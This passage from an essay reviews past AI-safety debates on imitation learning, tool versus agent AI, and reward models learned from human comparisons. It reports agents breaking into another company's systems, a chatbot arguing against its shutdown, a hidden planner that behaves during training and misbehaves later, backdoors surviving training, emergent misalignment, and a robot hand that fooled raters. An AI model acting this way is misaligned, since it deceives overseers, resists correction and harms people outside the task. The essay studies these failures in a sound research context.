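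One commenter replied that dangerous agents would probably arrive first, because an agent can model people in only as much detail as its goal requires, whereas an imitator has to spend effort on every human quirk. Cohen answered that anything capable of taking over the world would also need a good model of human strategy. David Krueger raised a different worry, from his *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), that a system learning to imitate people will probably learn to plan, because people plan, and may do so before it learns the limits within which people plan. Cohen pointed out that people in the recordings never take over the world, so a good predictor would quickly reject the hypothesis that they plan like superhuman schemers. Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure it settled the matter, because he was picturing a neural network that learns in sudden leaps,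 while Cohen was picturing an ideal statistical reasoner.

In 2023, when GPT-4 was already in use, Yudkowsky responded to people who found its training on human text reassuring. He argued that predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person. For example, some text on the internet gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such text by choosing the primes first, but predicting it requires factoring the product. He also argued that an actor who can predict exactly which mistakes a person will make does not have to be as error-prone as that person.

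These arguments are for three separate claims that people often confuse: that imitation will not produce useful ability, that a good imitator may contain something dangerous, and that an imitator cannot exceed the people it copies.

| Objector | Will it be useful? | Is there a danger inside? | Can it exceed people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, around 2015 | It may copy failures when it cannot copy successes | An inexact copy carries no guarantee | Yes, if it copies a person who has AI helpers |
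| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Weak systems would fail at it | An exact copy would need a superintelligence | He doubted that many human-level copies would add up to much more |
| Commenters on Cohen, 2019 | Dangerous agents would probably come first | Training may produce a planner with the wrong goals | Other kinds of AI would outperform it |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Not disputed | The predictor may think in ways quite unlike a person | Yes, the task has no human ceiling |

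### Rough imitation turned out to be useful

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a vast quantity of mostly human text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings. The resulting assistant can explain a contract or fix a program. An imitation of human writing that was good in some places and poor in others was enough to make the assistant useful, so developers didn't need to imitate any particular person exactly.

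This is evidence against the expectation that imitation would stay useless until it became dangerous. It is also partial evidence against the commenter's view that dangerous agents would come before good human imitations. He meant imitations accurate enough to be safe and capable enough to hold back other people's AI, and language models have not been shown to be either. Yudkowsky's prediction of failure was also about a system powerful enough to change the world's prospects, so a helpful chatbot does not refute it. But a newcomer in 2018 who rejected imitation because of these arguments would have rejected the method behind the most useful AI systems of the following years.

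Christiano's block-stacking argument has held up better. A model that lacks an expert's knowledge can still imitate the expert's tone, and language models do sometimes state false things in a confident, well-informed tone. The parallel is loose, but in both cases the system copies the part of the behaviour it can, which may not be the part anyone wanted. Christiano proposed having the system maximise a rater's score instead, and developers later did something similar when they trained models on human ratings.

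He also forecast what would happen as imitation was scaled up. His concern in *How common is imitation?* was that these methods might "simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented", not that they would become dangerous. Imitation has not stopped working, but developers have augmented it. Since late 2024, they have relied more and more on reinforcement learning from outcomes, in which a model tries a mathematical or programming problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result.

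### A copy can outdo its models

The idea that imitation stops at human level mostly reassured people outside the debate, and the early critics did not hold it in this form. For example, one of Yudkowsky's readers reported hearing from skilled Google engineers that even huge networks must stop at human intelligence, because the internet is only as intelligent as the people who wrote it.

A model trained to imitate people can do better than the average person it imitates. Suppose 100 clerks answer the same arithmetic question, and 60 get it right while the other 40 make different mistakes. A model that learns to predict their answers gives the right answer a probability of 60%. If it picks answers at random in these proportions, it is right as often as the average clerk. If it always gives the most probable answer, it is right every time.

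Text also often gives a result before the steps that led to it. One commenter imagined a model trained on chess games that name the winner before listing the moves. If asked to continue a game labelled as a win for White, a good enough predictor would have to find winning moves. Another commenter replied that such a model would still be matching patterns in human games, and that chess programs trained to win would easily beat it. The two points are compatible, because imitation is not limited to human level but may be a slow way to get far beyond it.

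Yudkowsky was therefore right about the limit of the task, but we can infer little from this about systems that remain far from the limit. Christiano answered with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so the game is extremely hard in one sense, but winning a third of the time is unremarkable. Similarly, the difficulty of perfect prediction does not show how intelligent GPT-4 is. Christiano thought it more useful to ask whether a model reaches its best answers by copying human steps of reasoning, or by some reasoning of its own that it then uses to predict people.

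### Is there something dangerous inside a good predictor?

Cohen returned to this question with Hutter in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which begins with a short argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they gained it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to imitate well.

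Cohen and Hutter then reply to six opposing arguments. In the oldest, from 2008, Yudkowsky argues that a good predictor must decide what to pay attention to, that it may contain a goal-seeking part to do this, and that this part could seek power in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part has only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. They argue that in the simplest view of the world that fits its experience, its choices have no effects outside the computer, so it would have no reason to try to influence anything there.

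The reply to Krueger extends what Cohen said in 2019. A model has to fit all its data, and it would be odd for one to predict that people act like people in nearly every context but plan with superhuman thoroughness in a few.

Another of the six objections is that a hidden planner could imitate people well during training to protect its own goals, then misbehave once it is in use. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would gradually remove this planner, because its only job during training is to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, which requires no planning. The 2024 backdoor experiment makes me less confident of this reply, since a planted bad behavior survived further training there while inactive, though this is only indirect evidence about a planner that arises by itself.

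When the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not their reasoning. The commenter argued that people may have failed to take total control because they lacked the ability rather than the will, and that there is no historical data on what a person would do with overwhelming power. On this view, imitators are safe mainly because they are weak, which matters a great deal if developers later make them stronger by other means. Another commenter added that some people do want most of humanity dead, and that someone could train an imitator on them.

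I think Cohen and Hutter have the stronger case on most points about pure imitators. The stories they criticise depend on a hidden planner with very particular beliefs, and the critics of imitation had not shown that training would produce one. But neither side has run the decisive test, because nobody is known to have built a system that is far more capable than people and has learned only by imitating them.

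### What human text puts into an assistant

Imitation can also cause harm without a hidden planner. People lie, threaten and sabotage, and they write stories about machines that do the same. A faithful imitator will learn all of it.

Most researchers now think that training on human text is, on balance, an advantage. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes leading researchers, including Russell and LeCun, debating as late as 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has since left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, told Transformer that pretraining on human data produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". A model that understands human values may still not act on them, and the article also mentions blackmail, deception and cheating in tests designed to bring out bad behaviour.

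Experiments have begun to separate the effects of different kinds of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them. The early critics had worried that a predictor might have hidden goals, and few expected that stories about AI, including their own, might influence how it behaves.

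A small amount of later training can also change how an assistant behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned.

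Since the code was the same in both cases, the difference must lie in what it implied about the assistant. Somebody who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably unpleasant in other ways, unlike somebody who helps a teacher. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a similar but more general account, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training selects and refines one. Part of this account is supported by 2025 work at OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern linked to toxic characters that became active in models like Betley's. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

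These results show the limits of Cohen and Hutter's reassurance. One argument they reject is that a model might cast itself as the superintelligence in a story and then take over the world. They reply that a human author could not write a plan that would work, so neither could an imitator of that author. This is a good answer to the worry about takeover, but a villain does not need a brilliant plan to give dangerous advice or sabotage a program, and Betley's models did misbehave in ordinary ways like these. The persona account also leaves Yudkowsky's question about the actor unanswered, because we can know which character a model plays without knowing whether the system behind the character has aims of its own.

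### When the training stops being imitation

Imitation is reassuring only as long as the system still resembles people. Reinforcement learning from outcomes strengthens whatever behavior gets the right result, whether or not a person would have done it that way. Once a model is trained this way, Byrnes stops taking its kindness at face value. Cohen and Hutter say their argument does not extend to agents trained to plan over the long term and to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents and leave imitators alone.

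Current systems fall between the two categories, since they begin as imitators and then learn from outcomes, increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks. Nobody has established how much of this later training a model can take before its human habits stop predicting its behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer early in 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. A developer who cites the good behaviour of today's assistants as evidence that imitation is safe has to show that the behaviour survives this training. The old arguments about perfect copies of people cannot settle whether it does.

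## Was it right to dismiss AI that only advises?

Training on outcomes is most dangerous in systems that act on their own over long tasks. One old proposal would avoid such systems by building AI that works out what to do and tells people, but doesn't carry it out. Supporters call this kind of system "tool AI", in contrast to an agent, which chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal.

The best-known case for tool AI came from an outsider, Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities for donors. In May 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then still called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part about tool AI. He complained that the Institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent and had published almost nothing to justify this assumption.

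### Google Maps as a model

Google Maps scores routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky argued that the program has no reason to trick users, because it gains nothing if they follow its advice. He thought nearly all software worked this way or easily could, so people should expect the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

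He had worked out the idea a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared many of the Institute's worries. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he sketches the program in a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to this:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they fit the request.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
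3. Score that outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. Report the winning action, with a display that lets the user explore its likely consequences.

An agent would have the same first three steps and then carry out the action. Since a programmer writes the steps separately, Karnofsky saw no difficulty in leaving out the last one. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal with a request to prevent human suffering. The program might propose killing all humans, or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person who reads both can reject it.

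Karnofsky answered some obvious objections. If the program needed more data, it could report this and let its users decide whether to provide it. If its makers wanted it to improve itself, they could let it do so for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool.

Tallinn worried most about the prediction step, where he thought all the hard problems were hidden. He also pointed out that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and sends whatever data the tool returns. Rival groups would feel strong pressure to do something similar, since waiting for a user wastes time.

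Karnofsky agreed that the conversion would probably be easy. He called the tool enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, including control of the world. But he expected people to wait until they were very confident it was safe before connecting such a program to something that acts. He wrote that hooking Google Maps up to drive a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

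Tallinn put the chance of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%. For it to happen, the first AGI would have to be a tool with no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought their remaining disagreements were mostly about philosophy and how people would behave, and had little to do with computer science.

### Yudkowsky's reply

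Yudkowsky replied for the Institute in 2012. He did not claim that tool AI was impossible, or even that it was the wrong choice. He argued that it was much less simple than it sounded, and that Karnofsky's pseudocode relied on four parts that nobody had specified:

- a way of understanding what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts what actions will lead to
- a planner that finds good actions without trying all of them
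- a way of explaining the chosen action to the user

The planner matters because no computer can check every possible action. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where a program can work out exactly what any sequence of moves does. It still took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner for real-world problems would have to use shortcuts, and its advice would depend on them as well as on the user's wishes.

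Good advice can be hard to explain because it may have no short justification. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to check. They could ask for plans that people can understand, but then the program needs a rule for scoring explanations, and that rule can go wrong too.

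Yudkowsky borrowed an example of this from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none, that the patient will die soon, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient loses hope and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. This could happen if the program aims to make its user's beliefs about the future accurate. If it aims at good outcomes instead, it might tell the patient a useful lie, and if it aims at the patient's happiness, it might recommend drugs. Yudkowsky argued that "only give advice" is an English phrase, and that a programmer still has to decide what the advice should achieve. He did not say that any one of these failures was certain.

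He concluded that making a tool safe would take much the same work as making an agent safe. Both must model the world and work out what their users mean, so the same specialists would be useful for either. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks that an expert in predicting orange sales could not predict banana sales.

Yudkowsky also rejected the charge of neglect. Many people had told the Institute that the answer was obvious, but each had a different answer. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AI, for example, while Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AI that values a certain kind of complexity in what it observes. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had not seen Tool AI as the obvious solution, and the leading AI textbook's pages on risk did not mention it. Most software also acts without waiting for approval. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting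 the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

This is a fair defence of the Institute's priorities, but it has no bearing on whether tool AI would work. The reply also leaves open the most important question, which is exactly what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about this but had not got far in stating it precisely. Without a precise answer, he could show that tool AI has hidden problems, but not how much safer or more dangerous it is than the alternative.

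### Karnofsky's rejoinder

Karnofsky answered that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about whether tools were feasible, safe and useful, and that he saw no clear way to settle this. He thought the Institute should have anticipated the strongest criticisms of its plans, even if it could not answer every one. His approach was close to ordinary software development, in which people build something and test it to see what it does. If AGI were built this way, its safety would depend mainly on the care of the people building it, and he doubted that a separate team of theorists could add much.

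The two also argued about whether people could see inside such a program. Karnofsky proposed a tool version of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Yudkowsky replied that the programs AIXI uses to make predictions may represent the world in any way at all, so its users could not read a plan from them. When Karnofsky pointed to the interfaces of existing software, Yudkowsky cited the program that won a Netflix prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to explain why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out, but neither man had checked.

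Commenters repeatedly raised two other objections. Some thought the idea of a tool was confused, and others thought agents would beat tools because agents don't have to wait for people. Karnofsky noted that the Institute's official replies had addressed neither. He answered the second by arguing that tools would be a faster route to useful AGI than agents built on the Institute's theory. He added that a developer reckless enough to release an untested agent would not slow down to use that theory anyway, so the remedy was security against such people.

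### The economic argument

In 2016, the independent writer Gwern Branwen developed the point about waiting into a full argument in the essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum discussion, quotes the essay's thesis that tool AIs will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act and learn for themselves.

To illustrate the claim about efficiency with invented numbers, suppose a task has 60 steps, the software needs ten seconds for each, and a person needs two minutes to read and approve each one. The task takes 10 minutes with the software alone and 130 with the person's review. If the software becomes ten times faster, the task takes one minute without review and 121 with it. Keeping a person in the loop therefore slows the task by a larger factor as the software improves, from 13 times as long to 121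 times as long.

The claim about intelligence is that acting is also a way to learn. A system that can run its own code sees the error message and can fix the mistake, whereas one that can only recommend code has to get it right without testing it. An agent can also choose which data to collect or which experiment to try next.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler defended a broader version of Karnofsky's idea. He proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical research, including the service of building new services. Some of these could be agents, but with limited tasks. Together, the services could do everything people want from AGI without any single system that pursues large goals of its own. Drexler quotes an example from MIRI in which an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap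 people for experiments. But real cancer research consists of many separate jobs, from modelling cells to running trials, and law and ethics already require people to oversee several of them.

On competition, Drexler distinguished tactics from strategy. Missile defence and financial trading are so fast that people will have to hand over control to AI. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People spent years drawing up even the plans for instant nuclear retaliation. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

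The distinction between strategy and tactics weakens the economic argument as it applies to generals and heads of government, but most work is closer to tactics. Someone who wants a program fixed or a trip booked has no strategic authority to protect and would rather not approve 60 steps. Drexler also conceded that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, that services working together might start to behave like an agent, and that people could use the services to deliberately build dangerous agents.

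### Could anyone build it?

It was right to dismiss AI that only advises, at least for AI that is broadly useful. The assistants that companies released between 2022 and 2024 mostly answered questions and gave advice. They could draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis, and the user decided what to do with the result.

Developers built most of the four parts Yudkowsky said were missing, without designing any of them separately. A model trained on human text and human ratings can usually tell what a user is asking for, predict the ordinary consequences of an action, suggest a plan and explain it in plain language. Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky's pseudocode was not a method, but anyone who concluded that the parts required a mathematical theory of safe AI was mistaken. Explanation is still the weakest part, because a fluent account of why a plan is good may not describe how the model arrived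 at it.

Karnofsky wrongly expected people to work out how the human brain makes predictions and run the same procedure on better hardware. Drexler was partly wrong too. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his own 2019 report, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for different services, whereas a single language model turned out to provide many of them.

By 2023, people still disagreed about who had won the 2012 debate. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since AI had become surprisingly general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another objected that models trained to predict people pick up some of their agency, and recalled that Microsoft's Sydney chatbot had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. A third thought the world was heading for just the kind of agents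 MIRI had feared. He said he would count himself very wrong if the most advanced systems of 2028 were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people, provided nobody had coordinated to hold agents back.

### Would it be safe?

An AI that only advises would be safer than an equally capable agent, but it still wouldn't be safe. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that in July OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A program that could only show text to a reader could not have done this without a person's help. Karnofsky was right that the Institute should have given this difference far more attention.

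However, the protection fails if the reader wants to do harm, which was Karnofsky's own worry, or cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, as with the DNA sequence. As the adviser becomes more capable, its users will more often have to trust advice they cannot check.

Drexler proposed scoring each plan an AI recommends on what would happen if the client carried it out, which at least partly answers some of Yudkowsky's worries about the aim of the advice. Suppose an adviser can recommend a careful plan worth 10 units to the client, who has a 30% chance of accepting it, or a flashy plan worth 6, which the client has a 90% chance of accepting. If developers score the adviser on expected results, the careful plan scores 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the flashy one 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the adviser will recommend the flashy plan or learn to push the careful one harder. Under Drexler's proposal, the careful plan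 scores 10 and the flashy one 6, and the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. But he warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, because clients choose their advisers.

Forecasts raise a further problem, because they can make themselves true. A patient might have a 60% chance of recovery if told "60%" but only a 20% chance if told "20%". Either forecast would be accurate once the patient heard it, so a program that aims only at accuracy could give either one, even though the first is better for the patient. In 2012, one of Karnofsky's readers noticed that his prediction step could mean predicting either what follows if people carry out an action or what follows if the program recommends it. A programmer can ask for the chance of recovery assuming the patient never hears the answer, but must first know to specify that assumption.

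In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues revived the idea of AI without goals as Scientist AI. In their design, one model proposes theories to explain data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions. Both estimate their own uncertainty. Bengio also founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the approach.

Scientist AI differs from Karnofsky's proposal because it is meant to estimate what is true, whereas his program searched for the action that best satisfied its user. It therefore doesn't need a utility function built from the user's request or a planner that maximises it, which are two of the four parts Yudkowsky said were missing. The design also removes most of the incentive to manipulate people. But people may still be unable to check its answers, and the designers still have to make sure that training never rewards an answer for its effect on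 the world. A user could also ask it for a weapon, even if the system has no goals of its own.

The proposal also takes some account of competition, since it includes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's next action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Developers could then sell agents and still get some benefit from a non-agentic system, but they would have to accept the cost and delay of the checks.

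### Would people keep it a tool?

Since 2025, the leading laboratories have sold agents that browse the web, write and run code, and work through long tasks with little supervision. The commenter's 2023 test doesn't end for another two years, but its main condition has already failed.

A simple agent of this kind is very close to what Tallinn described. A short program prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer, feeds the result back and repeats. Building one did not require a decision by a large company. Another participant in the 2023 discussion noted that people on the internet had already quickly begun to do it themselves. Developers have since made these agents much better by training models specifically for such work, but the step from tool to agent was as small as Tallinn had said.

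Karnofsky's forecast that people would wait until they were very confident of safety was therefore wrong, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. He had expected only a greedy or reckless programmer to release an unsafe agent, but ordinary companies did it gradually for ordinary customers, and each new permission saved somebody some work. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler already thought that general agents were easier to build than he had expected and that people would probably build them, though he still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent is worth more than a set of services.

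His prediction about strategy has held up better so far, since no head of government is known to have formally handed decisions to AI. This is weak evidence, because the systems are new and a leader who approves whatever an AI adviser suggests keeps authority only in name.

The economic argument thus predicted events best, and it came mainly from Tallinn, the commenters and Branwen. Yudkowsky touched on it when he wrote that asking for human advice is often too costly, but his reply rested on the difficulty of specifying a safe tool. A newcomer who gave up on tool AI in 2012 because of that difficulty would have abandoned something people went on to build and hundreds of millions now use. One who kept working on it would still have had to answer Tallinn's question of what would stop the owner from adding the loop.

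That objection is about incentives, so rules could change the answer. Branwen was pessimistic, and argued in 2021 that military promises to have a person authorise every drone strike had collapsed within a decade. A more hopeful commenter suggested that a small group of leading developers need only cooperate to keep AI a tool until people have used it to solve the safety problems of agents. Agents are already on sale, so those developers would now have to withdraw a product, or at least stop making it more capable.

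## Was it right to dismiss reward models learned from people?

Karnofsky's pseudocode for tool AI began by turning a request into a function that scores outcomes, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody had specified how to do this. One alternative is to have a machine learn the function from people's reactions, which developers now do routinely. They train a reward model to predict how people would judge a system's behaviour, then use RLHF to train the system to score well on it. A forerunner of this method dates from 2001, and Yudkowsky used it for years as an example of how alignment proposals go wrong.

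### Hibbard's loving machines

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, wanted to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with emotions. Laws are always ambiguous, he argued, and he didn't like the thought of a superintelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He proposed two stages instead:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
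2. Build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever they did and human unhappiness discourages it.

Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness and to value things like health and wealth. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people would raise it. His model was a mother's love for each of her children, which Hinton also recommended 24 years later. He thought the machines should have no values in their own interest. He gave no algorithm for either stage. He expected people to build intelligent machines within about a century.

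### Tiny smiling faces

In a draft chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would put a tiny smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it did, and were powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called these assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* describes Hibbard's objection as probably what most lay people would think.

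Yudkowsky answered at length in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. It makes two arguments, one about the recogniser and one about the goal, which people often conflate in later debates.

The argument about the recogniser is that examples never fully determine a concept. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he admitted might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It sorts another 100 photos perfectly, then does no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographers took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

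Yudkowsky noted that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of examples fits an enormous number of these divisions. Which one a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern its learning method favours. If a machine is trained only on smiles, frowns, cats and boats, none of its examples show how to classify a molecular smiley face. People reject the smiley at once, but Yudkowsky argued that they do so by drawing on everything else they care about, which the examples leave out.

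The argument about the goal assumes a perfect recogniser, one that labels every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then manufacture more faces. A more accurate recogniser would not help, because these really are smiling human faces.

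By 2004 Hibbard had added that people's expressions of agreement should correct the machine's model of happiness, which brought his scheme closer to modern RLHF. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

Some readers thought he had picked a poor example. One suggested a machine that drugs the water supply to make everyone deeply content, which it could do without being confused about faces. Another pointed out that a weak machine could earn far fewer smiles honestly than it could manufacture later. If it understood this, its main reason for behaving well early on would be to fool its programmers.

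The example is vivid, but it is less clear how much Yudkowsky was ruling out. In 2008 he wrote that a solution must "step outside the paradigm of induction on human-labeled training data", which sounds like advice to avoid reward models. Yet in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) he recommended detailed learning of human values as a basis for further refinement. He thought the problem was solvable, but not by a simple design.

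### Hibbard changes his mind

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to fix the recogniser in advance, and thought the machine should keep learning to recognise people and their emotions. By 2012 he had restated the goal as people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he withdrew the idea and accepted that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

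Hibbard credited the point to Hutter's 2005 book and Dewey's 2011 paper, but not to Yudkowsky. He still considered the smiley-face claim mistaken, but said that his admission made it moot. The two objections are closer than he allowed, because although he had rebutted the charge that his machine would mistake a smiley for a person, wiring people's faces into permanent smiles is also a way of modifying them to be easier to satisfy.

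### Learning from comparisons

People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, but they can usually say which of two things is better. Most reward models therefore learn from comparisons:

1. The system produces two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers to a question.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The reward model scores both, and training adjusts it so that its scores predict the person's choice.
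4. Reinforcement learning trains the system to produce behaviour that gets higher scores.

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training then widens the gap slightly if the person picks A. If they pick B, it narrows the gap by nearly three times as much, because that choice was more surprising. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both would change nothing.

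The formula includes an assumption about human error, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. It assumes that people tend to pick the option they prefer, but make more mistakes when they like the two options almost equally.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that surprisingly few human comparisons can be enough to train a reward model. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but awkward to define in code. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do a series of backflips. On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the programmed reward.

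Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. The resulting language models, called InstructGPT, were the direct forerunners of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

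These results showed that a machine can learn a useful standard of behaviour from human judgements, but they don't settle whether Hibbard's plan was safe. His machine would pursue the happiness it recognised for as long as it ran, whereas a chatbot is normally disconnected from its reward model after training. Developers can also stop training when they choose and discard a model that turns out badly.

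### What the inventors of RLHF knew

Shane Legg, an author of the 2017 paper, had probably read Yudkowsky's objection when it was new, before he co-founded DeepMind and worked on the backflip experiment. A later reader attributes to him a comment under *Magical Categories*. The commenter thought maximising happy faces was too shallow a goal to reflect what its designer wants, but he sided partly with Hibbard. He thought that a superintelligent machine might turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, but would not do so by mistaking faces for happy people.

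Christiano knew the LessWrong debates too. The backflip paper, which he wrote with Dario Amodei and others, cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. It also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an earlier paper by Christiano, Amodei and others that discusses reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

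Two features of the method respond to this kind of problem. First, Christiano and colleagues kept asking for new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changed. In Yudkowsky's story, the machine never sees a molecular smiley face during training, so nobody can correct it. Fresh comparisons let people correct new kinds of behaviour as they appear. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

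Fresh comparisons help only if people can see what is wrong. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to the rater to be grasping it.

The other feature came with language models. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved away from its starting point:

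training reward = r(answer) − c × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start).

A larger c keeps the system closer to its original behaviour. The penalty helps keep the text coherent, and Ziegler and colleagues also wanted it to keep the system in the range where the reward model's scores could be trusted. The InstructGPT researchers used a similar penalty to limit overoptimization.

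So the inventors knew the objection in general terms and built partial protections against it. It is harder to establish whether Yudkowsky deserves credit for these protections, because engineers who watched a Pong agent rally forever would have looked for a remedy even if they had never read about smiley faces. The inventors kept working despite the objection, and found ways to produce and measure in small systems the kind of fault that had been predicted for superintelligence.

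### How a higher score makes things worse

Overoptimization means pushing a score so far that the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. It happens because reward models make mistakes. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus some error. Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers mostly selects for quality, but choosing the highest-scoring of a million also selects for large upward errors. If some errors are very large, the top score may come almost entirely from error.

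Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

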